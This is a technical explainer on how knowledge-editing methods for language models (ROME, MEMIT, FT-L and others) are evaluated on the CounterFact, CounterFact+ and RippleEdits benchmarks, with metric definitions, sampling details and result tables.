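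Open-ended text has no single correct next word, so Meng and colleagues score its consistency with reference texts. For the Gazi University edit, these would be Wikipedia articles about organizations that really have their headquarters in Glasgow. The comparison has three steps:

1. Count the words in the generated text and in the reference text.
2. Give more weight to words that are rare in general, so that "Glasgow" counts for more than "the". This weighting is called TF-IDF.
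3. Treat the two lists of weighted counts as vectors, g and t, and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

consistency = (g · t) / (|g| |t|)

The result is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same weighted proportions. Meng and colleagues multiply it by 100. In the first version of the paper, unedited GPT-2 XL scored 31.9, FT-L 37.4, plain fine-tuning 40.5 and ROME 41.0. FT-L's gain over the unedited model was 60 percent of ROME's on this measure and 38 percent on the paraphrase score in the same version.

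The passages can show failures that these averages hide. After FT-L edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote in one passage that he worked with other scientists to develop vaccines. In another, which began "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", it wrote that he had discovered radium and radon, with no sign of the new field.

The consistency score measures word overlap, so the right vocabulary can raise it even when a passage is false or makes no sense. When ROME changed the hockey player Marián Hossa's sport to baseball, the model wrote that his greatest weakness was the lack of a good fastball, which is a reasonable use of the new fact. But the same passage called Hossa, who is Slovak, the first African American in the big leagues.

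Meng and colleagues therefore also asked 15 volunteers to rank passages for 50 edits. The volunteers found ROME's text much more consistent with the edits than FT-L's, but somewhat less fluent.

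## Choosing neighborhood subjects that share the true object

CounterFact's neighborhood prompts are about other subjects that share the edited subject's true object. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, for example, the Louvre should stay in Paris. Meng and colleagues find these subjects with a Wikidata query.

### The query and the sample

For an edit to the triple (s, r, o^c), the query collects every subject s′ that has the same object under the same relation:

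E = {s′ : (s′, r, o^c) is in Wikidata}

For the Eiffel Tower, r is the city where something is located and o^c is Paris. Meng and colleagues name the Champs-Élysées and the Louvre as possible members of E. They give the query only as a set, but in SPARQL, Wikidata's query language, it would look roughly like this:

```
SELECT ?neighbor WHERE {
  ?neighbor wdt:P131 wd:Q90 .
  FILTER(?neighbor != wd:Q243)
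}
```

P131 links a place to the administrative area that contains it, Q90 is Paris, and Q243 is the Eiffel Tower. The filter removes the Eiffel Tower, which would otherwise be among the results.

Meng and colleagues then put each subject in E into every ParaRel template for the relation and sample ten of the resulting prompts. Because they sample prompts, not subjects, the same name can come up more than once. In Danielle Darrieux's record, whose neighborhood prompts Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues reproduce in full, three of the ten are about the politician François Bayrou:

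- "François Bayrou, a native"
- "The native language of François Bayrou is"
- "The mother tongue of François Bayrou is"

The ten prompts therefore cover only eight people. In the Gazi University record, Agricultural Bank appears twice, so ten prompts cover nine organizations.

Three prompts about one person would be unlikely if the pool had been large. With 1,000 French speakers to draw from, the chance of the same person appearing three times in ten prompts is about one in 10,000, and Wikidata lists far more than 1,000. The pool was probably much smaller, perhaps because Meng and colleagues limited the number of results, although they don't mention a limit in their appendix.

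Prompts also recur across records. The 219,190 places hold only 82,650 distinct prompts, so each prompt appears 2.65 times on average. The test therefore provides less independent evidence than it would with 219,190 distinct prompts. If a model has never learned Bayrou's mother tongue, it may fail all three prompts about him in Darrieux's record and fail them again in other records.

The sampling also affects the wording. Only two of Darrieux's ten neighborhood prompts use the template from her edit prompt ("The mother tongue of {} is"), and the Gazi University record also has only two that match its own edit template. Edits made by a method like FT-L often depend on the exact wording. If such an edit made "English" the answer for every subject in Darrieux's template but had no effect on other wordings, eight of her ten neighborhood prompts would not show the damage.

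### Closeness inside the model

Meng and colleagues preferred these neighbors to random subjects because they expected the neighbors to be "close to s in latent space", meaning that the model should represent them with vectors similar to that of the edited subject, s. An edit should therefore be more likely to spill over to them.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the size of this spillover for ROME and related methods. These methods change a weight matrix W, which takes a vector representing the subject (the key) and returns a vector carrying facts about it (the value). The edit gives the subject's key k a new value v. For another subject, with the key k′, the matrix's output then changes by

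p × (v − Wk), where p = (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C describes how keys vary across ordinary Wikipedia text. The edited subject has a p of 1, so its output changes by the full amount. A subject with a p of 0.5 receives half the change, and one with a p of 0 receives none. Neighbors with a high p are therefore the best for detecting damage.

Hu and colleagues calculated p for pairs drawn from 128 CounterFact facts. Most values were near zero. They also list the 20 highest values in the first layer of four models, including these:

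| Pair | Same true object? | GPT-2 Small | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky | Yes (Russian) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Patrick Rambaud and Pierre Trabaud | Yes (French) | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1 | No (Apple, Microsoft) | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Vista | Yes (Microsoft) | 0.68 | 0.07 or less |
| Windows 2000 and Honda S2000 | No (Microsoft, Honda) | 0.61 or less | 0.13 |

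Many of the closest pairs share an object, as Meng and colleagues' reasoning predicts. But Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1 are just as close in GPT-J, although different companies make them, and Windows 2000 is closer to a Honda sports car than to Windows Vista.

The names may explain this. Hu and colleagues read each key at the last token of the subject's name, and in the first layer that key probably depends mostly on the token itself. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky have similar endings, as do Rambaud and Trabaud, and both operating systems end in ".1". Meng and colleagues applied FT-L to the first layer, but they applied ROME to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, where the keys may reflect more of a subject's meaning. The pairs in the table therefore don't show whether the reasoning holds for ROME.

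In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how editing GPT-2 XL changed the perplexity of about 30,000 Wikidata facts. A rise in perplexity meant that the model found a fact less probable than before. They grouped the facts by their number of steps from the edit, both in the database's network of facts and in a second network that links facts the model represents with similar vectors.

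A fact's distance from the edit in the database was a poor predictor of how much the edit would damage it. After a single ROME edit in one set of tests, perplexity fell by 2.20 for facts one step away and by 0.23 for facts two steps away, but rose by 4.69 for facts with no connection to the edit. In the similarity network, it rose by 1.05 for the nearest facts and fell by 0.96 for unconnected ones, as one would expect if damage spreads to similar representations. Plain fine-tuning showed the same contrast. But after 200 ROME edits, perplexity rose by roughly 200 to 250 at every distance in both networks, and in the similarity network it rose most for the unconnected facts.

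These results support testing facts that the model represents similarly, at least for single edits. They give less support to using Wikidata to find those facts. Two subjects that share an object are two steps apart in the database, but Wang and colleagues' two-step group also includes many other facts, so the study doesn't directly test CounterFact's neighbors.

The published records suggest that a shared object is a weak sign of similarity. Darrieux was an actress, but her eight neighbors are politicians, writers and scholars. Gazi University's neighbors include two soccer clubs, an airline and an intelligence agency, but no other university, although Ankara has several. Another French actress or university in Ankara might well have been more similar, but the sampling gives such subjects no priority.

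### What the test caught

Even with imperfect neighbors, the test revealed severe damage that the other two scores missed. These are the results for GPT-J:

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| FT-L | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Plain fine-tuning scores almost as well as ROME on efficacy and paraphrases, but its neighborhood score is 10.3 because it usually made the false target more probable than the true object for other subjects too. On neighborhood prompts, the true object led by 7.3 percentage points on average before the edit. After fine-tuning, the false target led by 50.7 points, while after ROME the true object still led by 5.2 points.

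Meng and colleagues show this damage in generated text. They edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, then prompted it about Robert Millikan, another physicist. The model edited with MEND wrote that Millikan worked in medicine and studied the immune system. The model edited with ROME wrote that he worked in astronomy, much as the unedited model had.

On GPT-J, ROME and FT-L differ by 0.3 points in neighborhood score, well within the margin of error, but by 51.2 points in paraphrase score. An editor that changes very little outside its edit prompt can do well on neighborhood prompts, so neither score alone is enough to judge an editor.

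### Scores before any edit

Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 78.1 on neighborhood prompts, so most of the gap between ROME's 75.4 and a perfect score existed before the edit.

The unedited neighborhood scores also nearly complement the share of edit prompts on which the model already prefers the false target:

| Unedited model | Neighborhood score | False target preferred on edit prompts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
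| GPT-2 Medium | 74.9 | 25.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 75.7 | 23.9 | 99.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.1 | 22.2 | 100.3 |
| GPT-J | 83.0 | 16.3 | 99.3 |

This suggests that both scores partly reflect a general preference between the two objects, though Meng and colleagues neither make nor test this inference. Suppose GPT-2 XL has learned little about either Darrieux or Bayrou and tends to assign "English" a higher probability than "French" after any question about a mother tongue. The false target would then be more probable for Darrieux, which adds to the 22.2 percent, and for Bayrou, which lowers the neighborhood score.

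The sums alone don't prove this. The edited subjects and their neighbors are similar kinds of subject and share a correct answer, so a model that had learned as much about one group as the other would produce sums near 100 anyway. A general preference can't explain the whole score either, because the true and false objects seem to come from much the same distribution, and a model that ignored the subject would be right only about half the time. But a mixture of recognition and general preference could produce the observed score. A model that recognized the right object on 56 percent of prompts and got half of the rest right through a general preference would score 78.

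Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, provide more direct evidence that a model can pass without having learned the fact. They gave 2,000 neighborhood prompts to an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and a second language model judged that 51 percent of its answers agreed with the dataset. The Llama model gave the true object a higher probability than the false target on 97.6 percent of the prompts where its answer agreed with the dataset, and still did so on 81.2 percent of those where it disagreed.

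They attribute this to preferences that don't depend on the question, such as a preference for answers whose words follow one another naturally. Partial knowledge may also contribute. A French-looking name could make "French" more probable than "Tamil" even when the model's first answer is something else.

### Side effects these neighbors miss

All the neighbors in a record have the same true object, so the test leaves out subjects with a different one. Suppose an edit changes the maker of Windows 8.1 from Microsoft to Nokia. Every neighborhood prompt would be about another Microsoft product, so the test would miss any effect on Mac OS X 10.1, an Apple product. In GPT-J's first layer, the p between Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1 is 1.00, so an edit there would change the layer's output as much for one as for the other. CounterFact also has attribute prompts, which are about subjects that already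 have the new object, but the main scores don't use them.

The neighborhood prompts also leave out the edited subject's other relations, which RippleEdits later tested. For example, *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) notes that changing the musician Prince's sibling shouldn't change his mother. By Meng and colleagues' reasoning, such facts should be among the most likely to be damaged, because ROME and MEMIT use the subject's name to find the place to edit. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) compared the keys for two facts about the same subject in GPT-J and found that their cosine similarity approached 1, the highest possible value. When MEMIT edited both facts, the first edit succeeded much less often than when the two facts had different subjects.

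ROME has a partial safeguard. While searching for the new value, it penalizes changes in how the model continues "{} is a" with the subject's name in the gap. This helps the model keep describing Prince as a musician, but it doesn't directly protect the model's answer about his mother's name, and no neighborhood prompt would reveal a change in that answer.

The neighborhood prompts also don't mention the edited subject, so they miss damage that appears only when the prompt names it. In an example from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome also gives Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace if the prompt mentions the Louvre first. Their dataset, CounterFact+, tests for this.

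Finally, the score compares only two objects, so it can miss a shift to a third answer. Here is an example with invented probabilities for the prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is":

| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| French (true object) | 40% | 38% |
| English (false target) | 5% | 3% |
| Latin | 30% | 50% |
| All other words | 25% | 9% |

The model's most probable answer changes from French to Latin, which is wrong, but the model still passes because French is more probable than English. The average gap in probability, which Meng and colleagues also report, wouldn't reveal the change either, because French is 35 percentage points more probable than English before and after the edit.

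To catch such shifts, Liu and colleagues compared the edited model's most probable next token with the unedited model's. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 at once. The neighborhood score fell only from 89.3 to 87.7, but the most probable next token stayed the same on 76.8 percent of the prompts.

They then varied the MEMIT setting that controls how strongly the method protects other facts. Across a ten-thousandfold range, the neighborhood score stayed between 87.1 and 89.7, while the share of unchanged tokens ranged from 74.1 to 95.4 percent. With the strongest protection, the neighborhood score was slightly higher than the unedited model's.

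A changed token isn't necessarily a new error, since the model may only have started its answer differently. In the test with 2,000 edits, the share of prompts on which the model gave exactly the dataset's answer rose from 21.3 to 23.4 percent. The edits may have taught the model to name the object directly instead of beginning with another phrase. The share of unchanged tokens therefore measures how much the model's behavior changed, but not how much of the change is harmful.

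The neighborhood score can still detect severe damage in newer models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an editor called RLEdit lowered the score to 49.2 and left the most probable token unchanged on only 2.6 percent of prompts. The score is less reliable at detecting moderate changes, especially those that don't favor the false target. It remains in use, though. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* measures specificity with the same two-object comparison.

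## CounterFact+: stating the edit before each neighborhood prompt

An edited model may answer CounterFact's neighborhood prompts correctly but get them wrong when a sentence about the edited subject comes first. To test for this, in 2023 Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues created CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement before every neighborhood prompt. On GPT-J, the added sentence more than halved the neighborhood scores of ROME and MEMIT. It also lowered the unedited model's score, so editing doesn't account for the whole drop.

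### Loud facts

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the underlying problem "loud facts". In the Louvre example described earlier, a ROME edit to GPT-2 Medium also affected the model's answer about Obama's birthplace. In another example, mentioning the museum raised the scores of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". The highest next-word score also rose sharply, which suggests that the edit did more than swap "Paris" for "Rome". These examples come from inspecting outputs by hand, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

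ROME and MEMIT make this kind of error likely because they act on the last token of the subject's name. The model processes text from left to right, so its computation at that token is the same whatever question follows the name.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, note that an edit might therefore teach the model to give the new object only when a prompt asks for one particular fact about the subject, or to give it whenever the subject appears. They edited versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with MEMIT, then asked about other facts about the edited subject. The models preferred the new object to the correct answer in 70 to 75 percent of cases. When the questions kept the relation but changed the subject, as CounterFact's neighborhood prompts do, the figure was only 18 to 21 percent.

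### The added sentence

For Danielle Darrieux's record, the change to a neighborhood prompt looks like this:

| Dataset | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | The native language of Montesquieu is | French |
| CounterFact+ | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is | French |

The added sentence is the edit prompt followed by the false target, and it comes before each of the record's ten neighborhood prompts. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the benchmark "dynamic" because the test prompts change with the edit.

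CounterFact+ uses the same subjects and false targets as CounterFact, so the limits of the original selection remain. It also has no prompts like the question about Obama's birthplace, because all of its prompts concern the relation that the edit changed.

One sentence in the paper misstates the search CounterFact uses to find these neighbors. It gives the relation and object as "mother tongue" and "English", which would return native speakers of English. The paper's formula correctly uses the true object, o^c, which is French, and the people in the published record are French speakers.

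### Neighborhood KL divergence

To catch shifts to a third answer such as "Vatican", which the neighborhood score misses, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added a measure called Neighborhood KL divergence (NKL). It compares the edited and unedited models' probabilities for every possible next token:

NKL = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P\*(w)), summed over every token w in W

- W is the model's vocabulary, and w is one token in it.
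- P(w) is the probability that the unedited model gives to w as the next token.
- P\*(w) is the probability that the edited model gives to w after the same prompt.

The result is 0 if the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. The published figure is an average over all the neighborhood prompts.

Consider again the invented probabilities for Montesquieu's native language, where an edit moves the model's first choice from French to Latin without making English more probable. Treating "all other words" as a single token and using natural logarithms gives these terms:

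| Next word | P | P\* | P log(P / P\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| English | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Latin | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| All other words | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The total is about 0.15. The term for Latin is negative because Latin's probability went up, but other words lost that probability, and their positive terms outweigh Latin's.

NKL also doesn't need a correct answer, so it works even on prompts about people the model has never learned about. In 2026, Liu and colleagues used the same divergence as a baseline and argued for defining specificity as the similarity between a model's behavior before and after an edit. NKL's drawback is that it counts harmless changes as well as harmful ones, as does the comparison of most probable tokens described earlier.

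### Scores with and without the sentence

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and FT-L on GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, making one edit at a time. They report no MEMIT results for GPT-2 Medium. The last column below is each editor's drop minus the unedited model's drop.

| Model | Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop | Drop beyond the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
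| GPT-2 Medium | None | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.29 | |
| | FT-L | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| | ROME | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.26 | |
| | FT-L | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| | ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| | MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| GPT-J | None | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | |
| | FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
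| | MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

On GPT-J, MEMIT scores best of the three editors on CounterFact, but FT-L scores best on CounterFact+. FT-L also leads on both smaller models once the prompts state the edit. However, its paraphrase scores are low, so these results don't make it the best editor.

NKL ranks the methods slightly differently. When the prompts include the sentence, FT-L has the lowest divergence on GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J, but MEMIT has the lowest on GPT-2 XL. On GPT-J, adding the sentence multiplies the divergence by about 5 for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for FT-L.

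The published NKL values are too small to match the formula. On GPT-2 XL with the added sentence, the true object's probability is on average 8 percentage points higher than the false target's before editing and 38 points lower after a ROME edit. By Pinsker's inequality, a shift that large requires an average divergence of roughly 0.1 or more, but the published value is 0.000033. The code may have divided each sum by the vocabulary size, about 50,000 tokens. If so, the true value would be near 1.7, and comparisons between editors on the same model would still hold.

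### How much the false sentence explains

The main objection to CounterFact+ is that the added sentence is false and can mislead an unedited model. The sentence also ends with the false target, so "English" appears in the prompt shortly before the test compares "English" with "French". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that recency bias, a tendency to repeat what appeared recently in the prompt, may explain the unedited models' lower scores.

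Even text that doesn't name a wrong answer can lower a model's accuracy. In *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023) put an unrelated definition before multiple-choice questions about new entities, and accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points for both GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo. On CounterFact+, GPT-2 XL's neighborhood score fell by 26 points. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but one would expect a larger drop when the added text contains the wrong answer.

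The sentence can also help an unedited model. On GPT-J, the true object's average lead rose from 7 to 11 percentage points with the sentence present, even though the neighborhood score fell. The sentence probably raises the probability of both "French" and "English" by making it clearer that the next word should be a language. "French" may gain more if the model has learned that Montesquieu spoke French, but otherwise "English" may become the more likely of the two because it has just appeared.

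Subtracting the unedited model's drop of 0.20 on GPT-J leaves about 0.05 for FT-L, 0.26 for ROME and 0.22 for MEMIT. This assumes that the sentence alone costs an edited model exactly as much as it costs an unedited one. That may be wrong in either direction:

- **The subtraction may remove too much.** Out of 100 prompts, ROME loses 46 and the unedited model loses 20. If the edit and the sentence spoil different prompts, the edit is responsible for 26. But if mentioning Darrieux would have spoiled 14 of those 20 prompts anyway, the edit is responsible for 40.
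- **It may remove too little.** An edited model may be more easily swayed by a false sentence that agrees with its edit. Some of the 26 lost prompts would then depend on the sentence and the edit together, and the model might answer them correctly if the text mentioned Darrieux without calling her a native speaker of English.

Comparing the edited and unedited models on the same CounterFact+ prompts avoids this assumption, because only the edit can cause a difference in their scores. On GPT-J, FT-L scores 0.09 below the unedited model, MEMIT 0.23 and ROME 0.30. These gaps also include the small amount of damage that CounterFact had already detected.

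Neither calculation can show whether the subject's name or the false statement triggers the errors. A prompt that names the subject without the false statement, such as "Danielle Darrieux was an actress. The native language of Montesquieu is", would help to separate the two, but CounterFact+ has no such prompts. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the name alone can have a large effect, although their questions were about the edited subject itself.

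The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of the damage than on its existence. The test also resembles ordinary use, since an edited model may well generate a sentence stating the new fact and then continue to a related subject.

### Later tests of the same kind

Other researchers soon reused the method under different names. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, called it "Distract Neighbor" and applied it to 804 CounterFact records. One prompt reads "The language of Goodfellas is Tamil. The language of Titanic is". They counted an answer as correct if it matched the model's answer before the edit. On GPT-J, ROME scored 50.4 and MEMIT 60.5, compared with 93.6 and 97.2 on ordinary neighborhood prompts.

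The method that Yao and colleagues label FT-L did worst, at 9.5, whereas FT-L did best on CounterFact+. The rankings differ because they used the label for fine-tuning without a cap on weight changes. Uncapped fine-tuning had already scored only 1.0 on the ordinary prompts.

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) includes a similar test called Prefix Distraction. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 54.6, FT-L 40.1 and ROME 15.2, all within about three points of their CounterFact+ results. MEMIT scored only 20.6, compared with about 32 on CounterFact+.

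Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest follow-up, in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. They ran ROME on all 21,919 CounterFact records with GPT-J and closely reproduced the original result. Stating the edit before each neighborhood prompt lowered the unedited model's score from 82.9 to 62.7 and ROME's from 78.5 to 29.4. They also tested five models on 1,683 facts, about half from CounterFact and half from another Wikidata collection, after using GPT-4 to filter the test prompts.

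| Model | Parameters | Unedited, ordinary prompts | Unedited, with sentence | ROME, with sentence | MEMIT, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 76.4 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 32.6 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 82.4 | 62.0 | 30.4 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 87.2 | 64.3 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 83.5 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 80.6 | 58.3 | 8.8 | 16.2 |

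The paper also gives a lower score for MEMIT on GPT-J, but that score is identical to the one for Llama 3 and is probably a copying error.

Adding the sentence lowers every unedited model's score by 20 to 23 points, so the confound is about the same size in all of them. The damage from editing varies much more. ROME scores 12 points below unedited Llama 3 but 50 points below unedited GPT-NeoX, and MEMIT does worse than ROME on all three Llama-type models. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had seen preliminary signs that specificity improves with model size, but GPT-NeoX, the largest model here, does worst. That may be partly due to poor settings for that model, since ROME also made its generated text noticeably more repetitive.

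Methods that keep edits outside the model's original weights can have the same problem. SERAC stores edits in a separate memory and uses a classifier to detect when a prompt concerns one of them. In Yao and colleagues' tests, its score fell from 98.9 to 39.2 when the prompts included the edit. The classifier probably matched the added sentence to the stored edit, so SERAC applied the edit to the question that followed.

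### Why the edited subject distracts the model

Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier word influences the next prediction. Each of a model's many attention heads has its own weights over the earlier words. In what they call "attention drift", some heads gave far more weight to the edited subject's name after a ROME edit on GPT-J, even when the question was about someone or something else.

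The amount of drift had a correlation of 0.49 with the false target's probability. To test whether drift contributed to that probability, the researchers copied the unedited model's attention weights into ten consecutive layers of the edited model. This raised the true object's probability by as much as 29 percent in relative terms and lowered the false target's by 54 percent.

They then added a penalty to the editing procedure for any attention head that gives the subject's name more weight than any head in the same layer did before the edit. On the full CounterFact dataset, this raised ROME's score with the added sentence from 29.4 to 48.6 and lowered its paraphrase score from 99.3 to 96.4. The prompts contained the same false sentence in both cases, so the 19-point gain came entirely from the penalty. ROME still scored 14 points below the unedited model.

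*Context Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* also puts distracting text before prompts, but it tests whether the model still recalls the edited fact, not whether it still recalls other facts. An editor could do well on that test by making the model favor the new object so strongly that no preceding text changes its answer. CounterFact+ would penalize that editor if the new object also appeared in answers about other subjects.

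### A different dataset called CounterFactPlus

Some papers use the name "CounterFactPlus" for an unrelated set of 1,031 reasoning questions. Yao and colleagues built that set from CounterFact records to test portability, their term for whether a model can use an edited fact in further reasoning. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and people checked them. Yao and colleagues don't use the name CounterFactPlus in their paper.

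Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) use the name CounterFact+ in *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* and credit the dataset to Yao's group. In one record, the edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The question is which famous food people associate with the city he comes from, and the new answer is cheesesteaks.

A high score on CounterFact+ means the edit did not spread to facts that should stay the same, while a high score on CounterFactPlus means it did spread to a fact that should change. Zhang and colleagues report that ROME raised GPT-J's CounterFactPlus score from 11.4 to 29.7. Someone who mistook this for a CounterFact+ result would conclude that ROME had made the model more specific.

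Yao and colleagues add to the confusion by including both kinds of test in one paper and calling the CounterFact+ method Distract Neighbor. The metric is usually the best way to tell which dataset a paper used. Papers normally report results for the reasoning questions as a "portability score" and results for CounterFact+ as a neighborhood score or NKL.

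## RippleEdits: testing facts up to two steps from the edit

CounterFact and CounterFact+ test a model with prompts about the relation that an edit changed, but they don't test whether the model's other answers fit the new fact. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test this. In their opening example, an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, so the model should also name him as a sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. They call these further changes the edit's ripple effect.

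RippleEdits treats a model's knowledge as a collection of fact triples. An edit changes (s, r, o^c) to (s, r, o*), and its ripple effect is the set of triples the model has to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. The edit's severity is the number of triples in that set. Moving Rome from Italy to France is severe because it also changes the Colosseum's country and the language people speak in the city, among many other facts. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling affects far fewer facts. Because a ripple effect can be very large, RippleEdits covers only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object in Wikidata.

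### Six tests of one edit

The edit to Prince adds Nicholas Carminowe as his sibling. Prince's sister, Tyka Nelson, should still count as his sibling after the edit. CounterFact scores every edit as a replacement, but Cohen and colleagues distinguish between modifying a fact and injecting a new one, which is added to any existing correct answers.

| Test | Query in Prince's case | Expected answer |
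|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
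| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The first four tests check for changes that the edit should cause, and the last two check facts that should stay the same. Logical generalization relies on rules about relations. The sibling relation is symmetric, so if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, Prince is also Carminowe's sibling.

In Compositionality I, the edited fact comes first in the chain, and the model goes from Prince to Carminowe and then to Carminowe's profession. In Compositionality II, it comes second, and the model has to get from Paisley Park Records to Prince before it can use the edit. The second test might be expected to be harder for ROME and MEMIT, which use the subject's name to locate their edits, because the prompt doesn't contain that name.

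CounterFact does not test other names for the subject or the subject's other relations. RippleEdits tests both, under subject aliasing and relation specificity, but it has no paraphrases of the edit and no neighborhood subjects. Cohen and colleagues intended it to complement CounterFact.

### From Wikidata triples to test queries

Each relation in RippleEdits needs its own hand-written template and rules, so Cohen and colleagues limited the benchmark to 54 relations. They built it in four steps.

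**1. Collecting facts.** The facts come from Wikidata in three subsets.

| Subset | Source of the facts | Edits | Queries per edit | Average daily views of the subject's Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | Triples modified during a 250-day period after July 2022 | 2,000 | 26.8 | 190 |
| Random | Entities from ten groups, sorted by how many triples Wikidata has about them | 1,000 | 18.8 | 68 |
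| Popular | Subjects whose page was among Wikipedia's 1,000 most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022 | 1,000 | 25.6 | 7,377 |

Cohen and colleagues say the benchmark has 5,000 edits, but the subsets add up to 4,000. The random subset may explain the difference. They describe sampling 200 facts from each of the ten groups, which would yield 2,000 random facts instead of 1,000 and bring the total to 5,000.

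RippleEdits uses recent facts as edits without altering them, assuming that the model's training ended before they appeared in Wikidata. For random and popular facts, Cohen and colleagues drew a false target from the same relation, much as Meng and colleagues did for CounterFact. They sampled 100,000 triples with that relation and picked an object from them that differed from the true one. One resulting edit changes Bill Gates's spouse from Melinda Gates to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina.

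The RippleEdits paper describes the collected objects as a set. If that means each object appears only once, a rare object is as likely to be chosen as a common one, whereas CounterFact seems to favor common objects. The targets would then be more varied, but a model would also have learned less about many of them, which matters for Compositionality I because it depends on facts about the new object.

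**3. Generating the tests.** For each relation, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand the relations that depend on it. For "mother", these include sibling, brother, sister, aunt and uncle. The researchers also wrote a rule for working out the new answer for each dependent relation, and these rules produce the logical generalization queries. The subject's facts under relations not on the list become relation specificity queries.

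The composition queries follow Wikidata's links one step out from the new object or one step back from the subject. Wikidata also supplies the subject's aliases and any other correct objects.

**4. Writing the prompts.** A template such as "The date of birth of {} is" turns each triple into text.

RippleEdits has about 98,000 queries, divided unevenly among its six tests. The two composition tests make up nearly two-thirds of the queries for recent facts, while the preservation test has only about one query for every two edits.

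Cohen and colleagues checked 200 queries by hand and found that all were sound and 98.5 percent were grammatical. They counted a query as sound if its subject, relation and object were of compatible types, so a query about the capital of a politician would fail. The check did not establish that each edit determines the expected answer.

### Scores for methods that change the weights

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues ran ROME on four main models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion parameters. They also tested MEMIT on the two smallest and MEND on GPT-2 XL. They scored only successful edits, and only queries that relied on facts the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, average scores over the six tests ranged from 38 to 66 percent.

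MEMIT's results on GPT-2 XL show how much those averages conceal:

| Test | Recent | Random | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 21.8 | 58.4 | 6.7 |
| Compositionality I | 30.3 | 30.5 | 45.2 |
| Compositionality II | 46.2 | 49.8 | 21.2 |
| Subject aliasing | 92.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 20.0 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 56.8 | 36.2 | 24.3 |
| Average | 58.0 | 49.1 | 49.6 |

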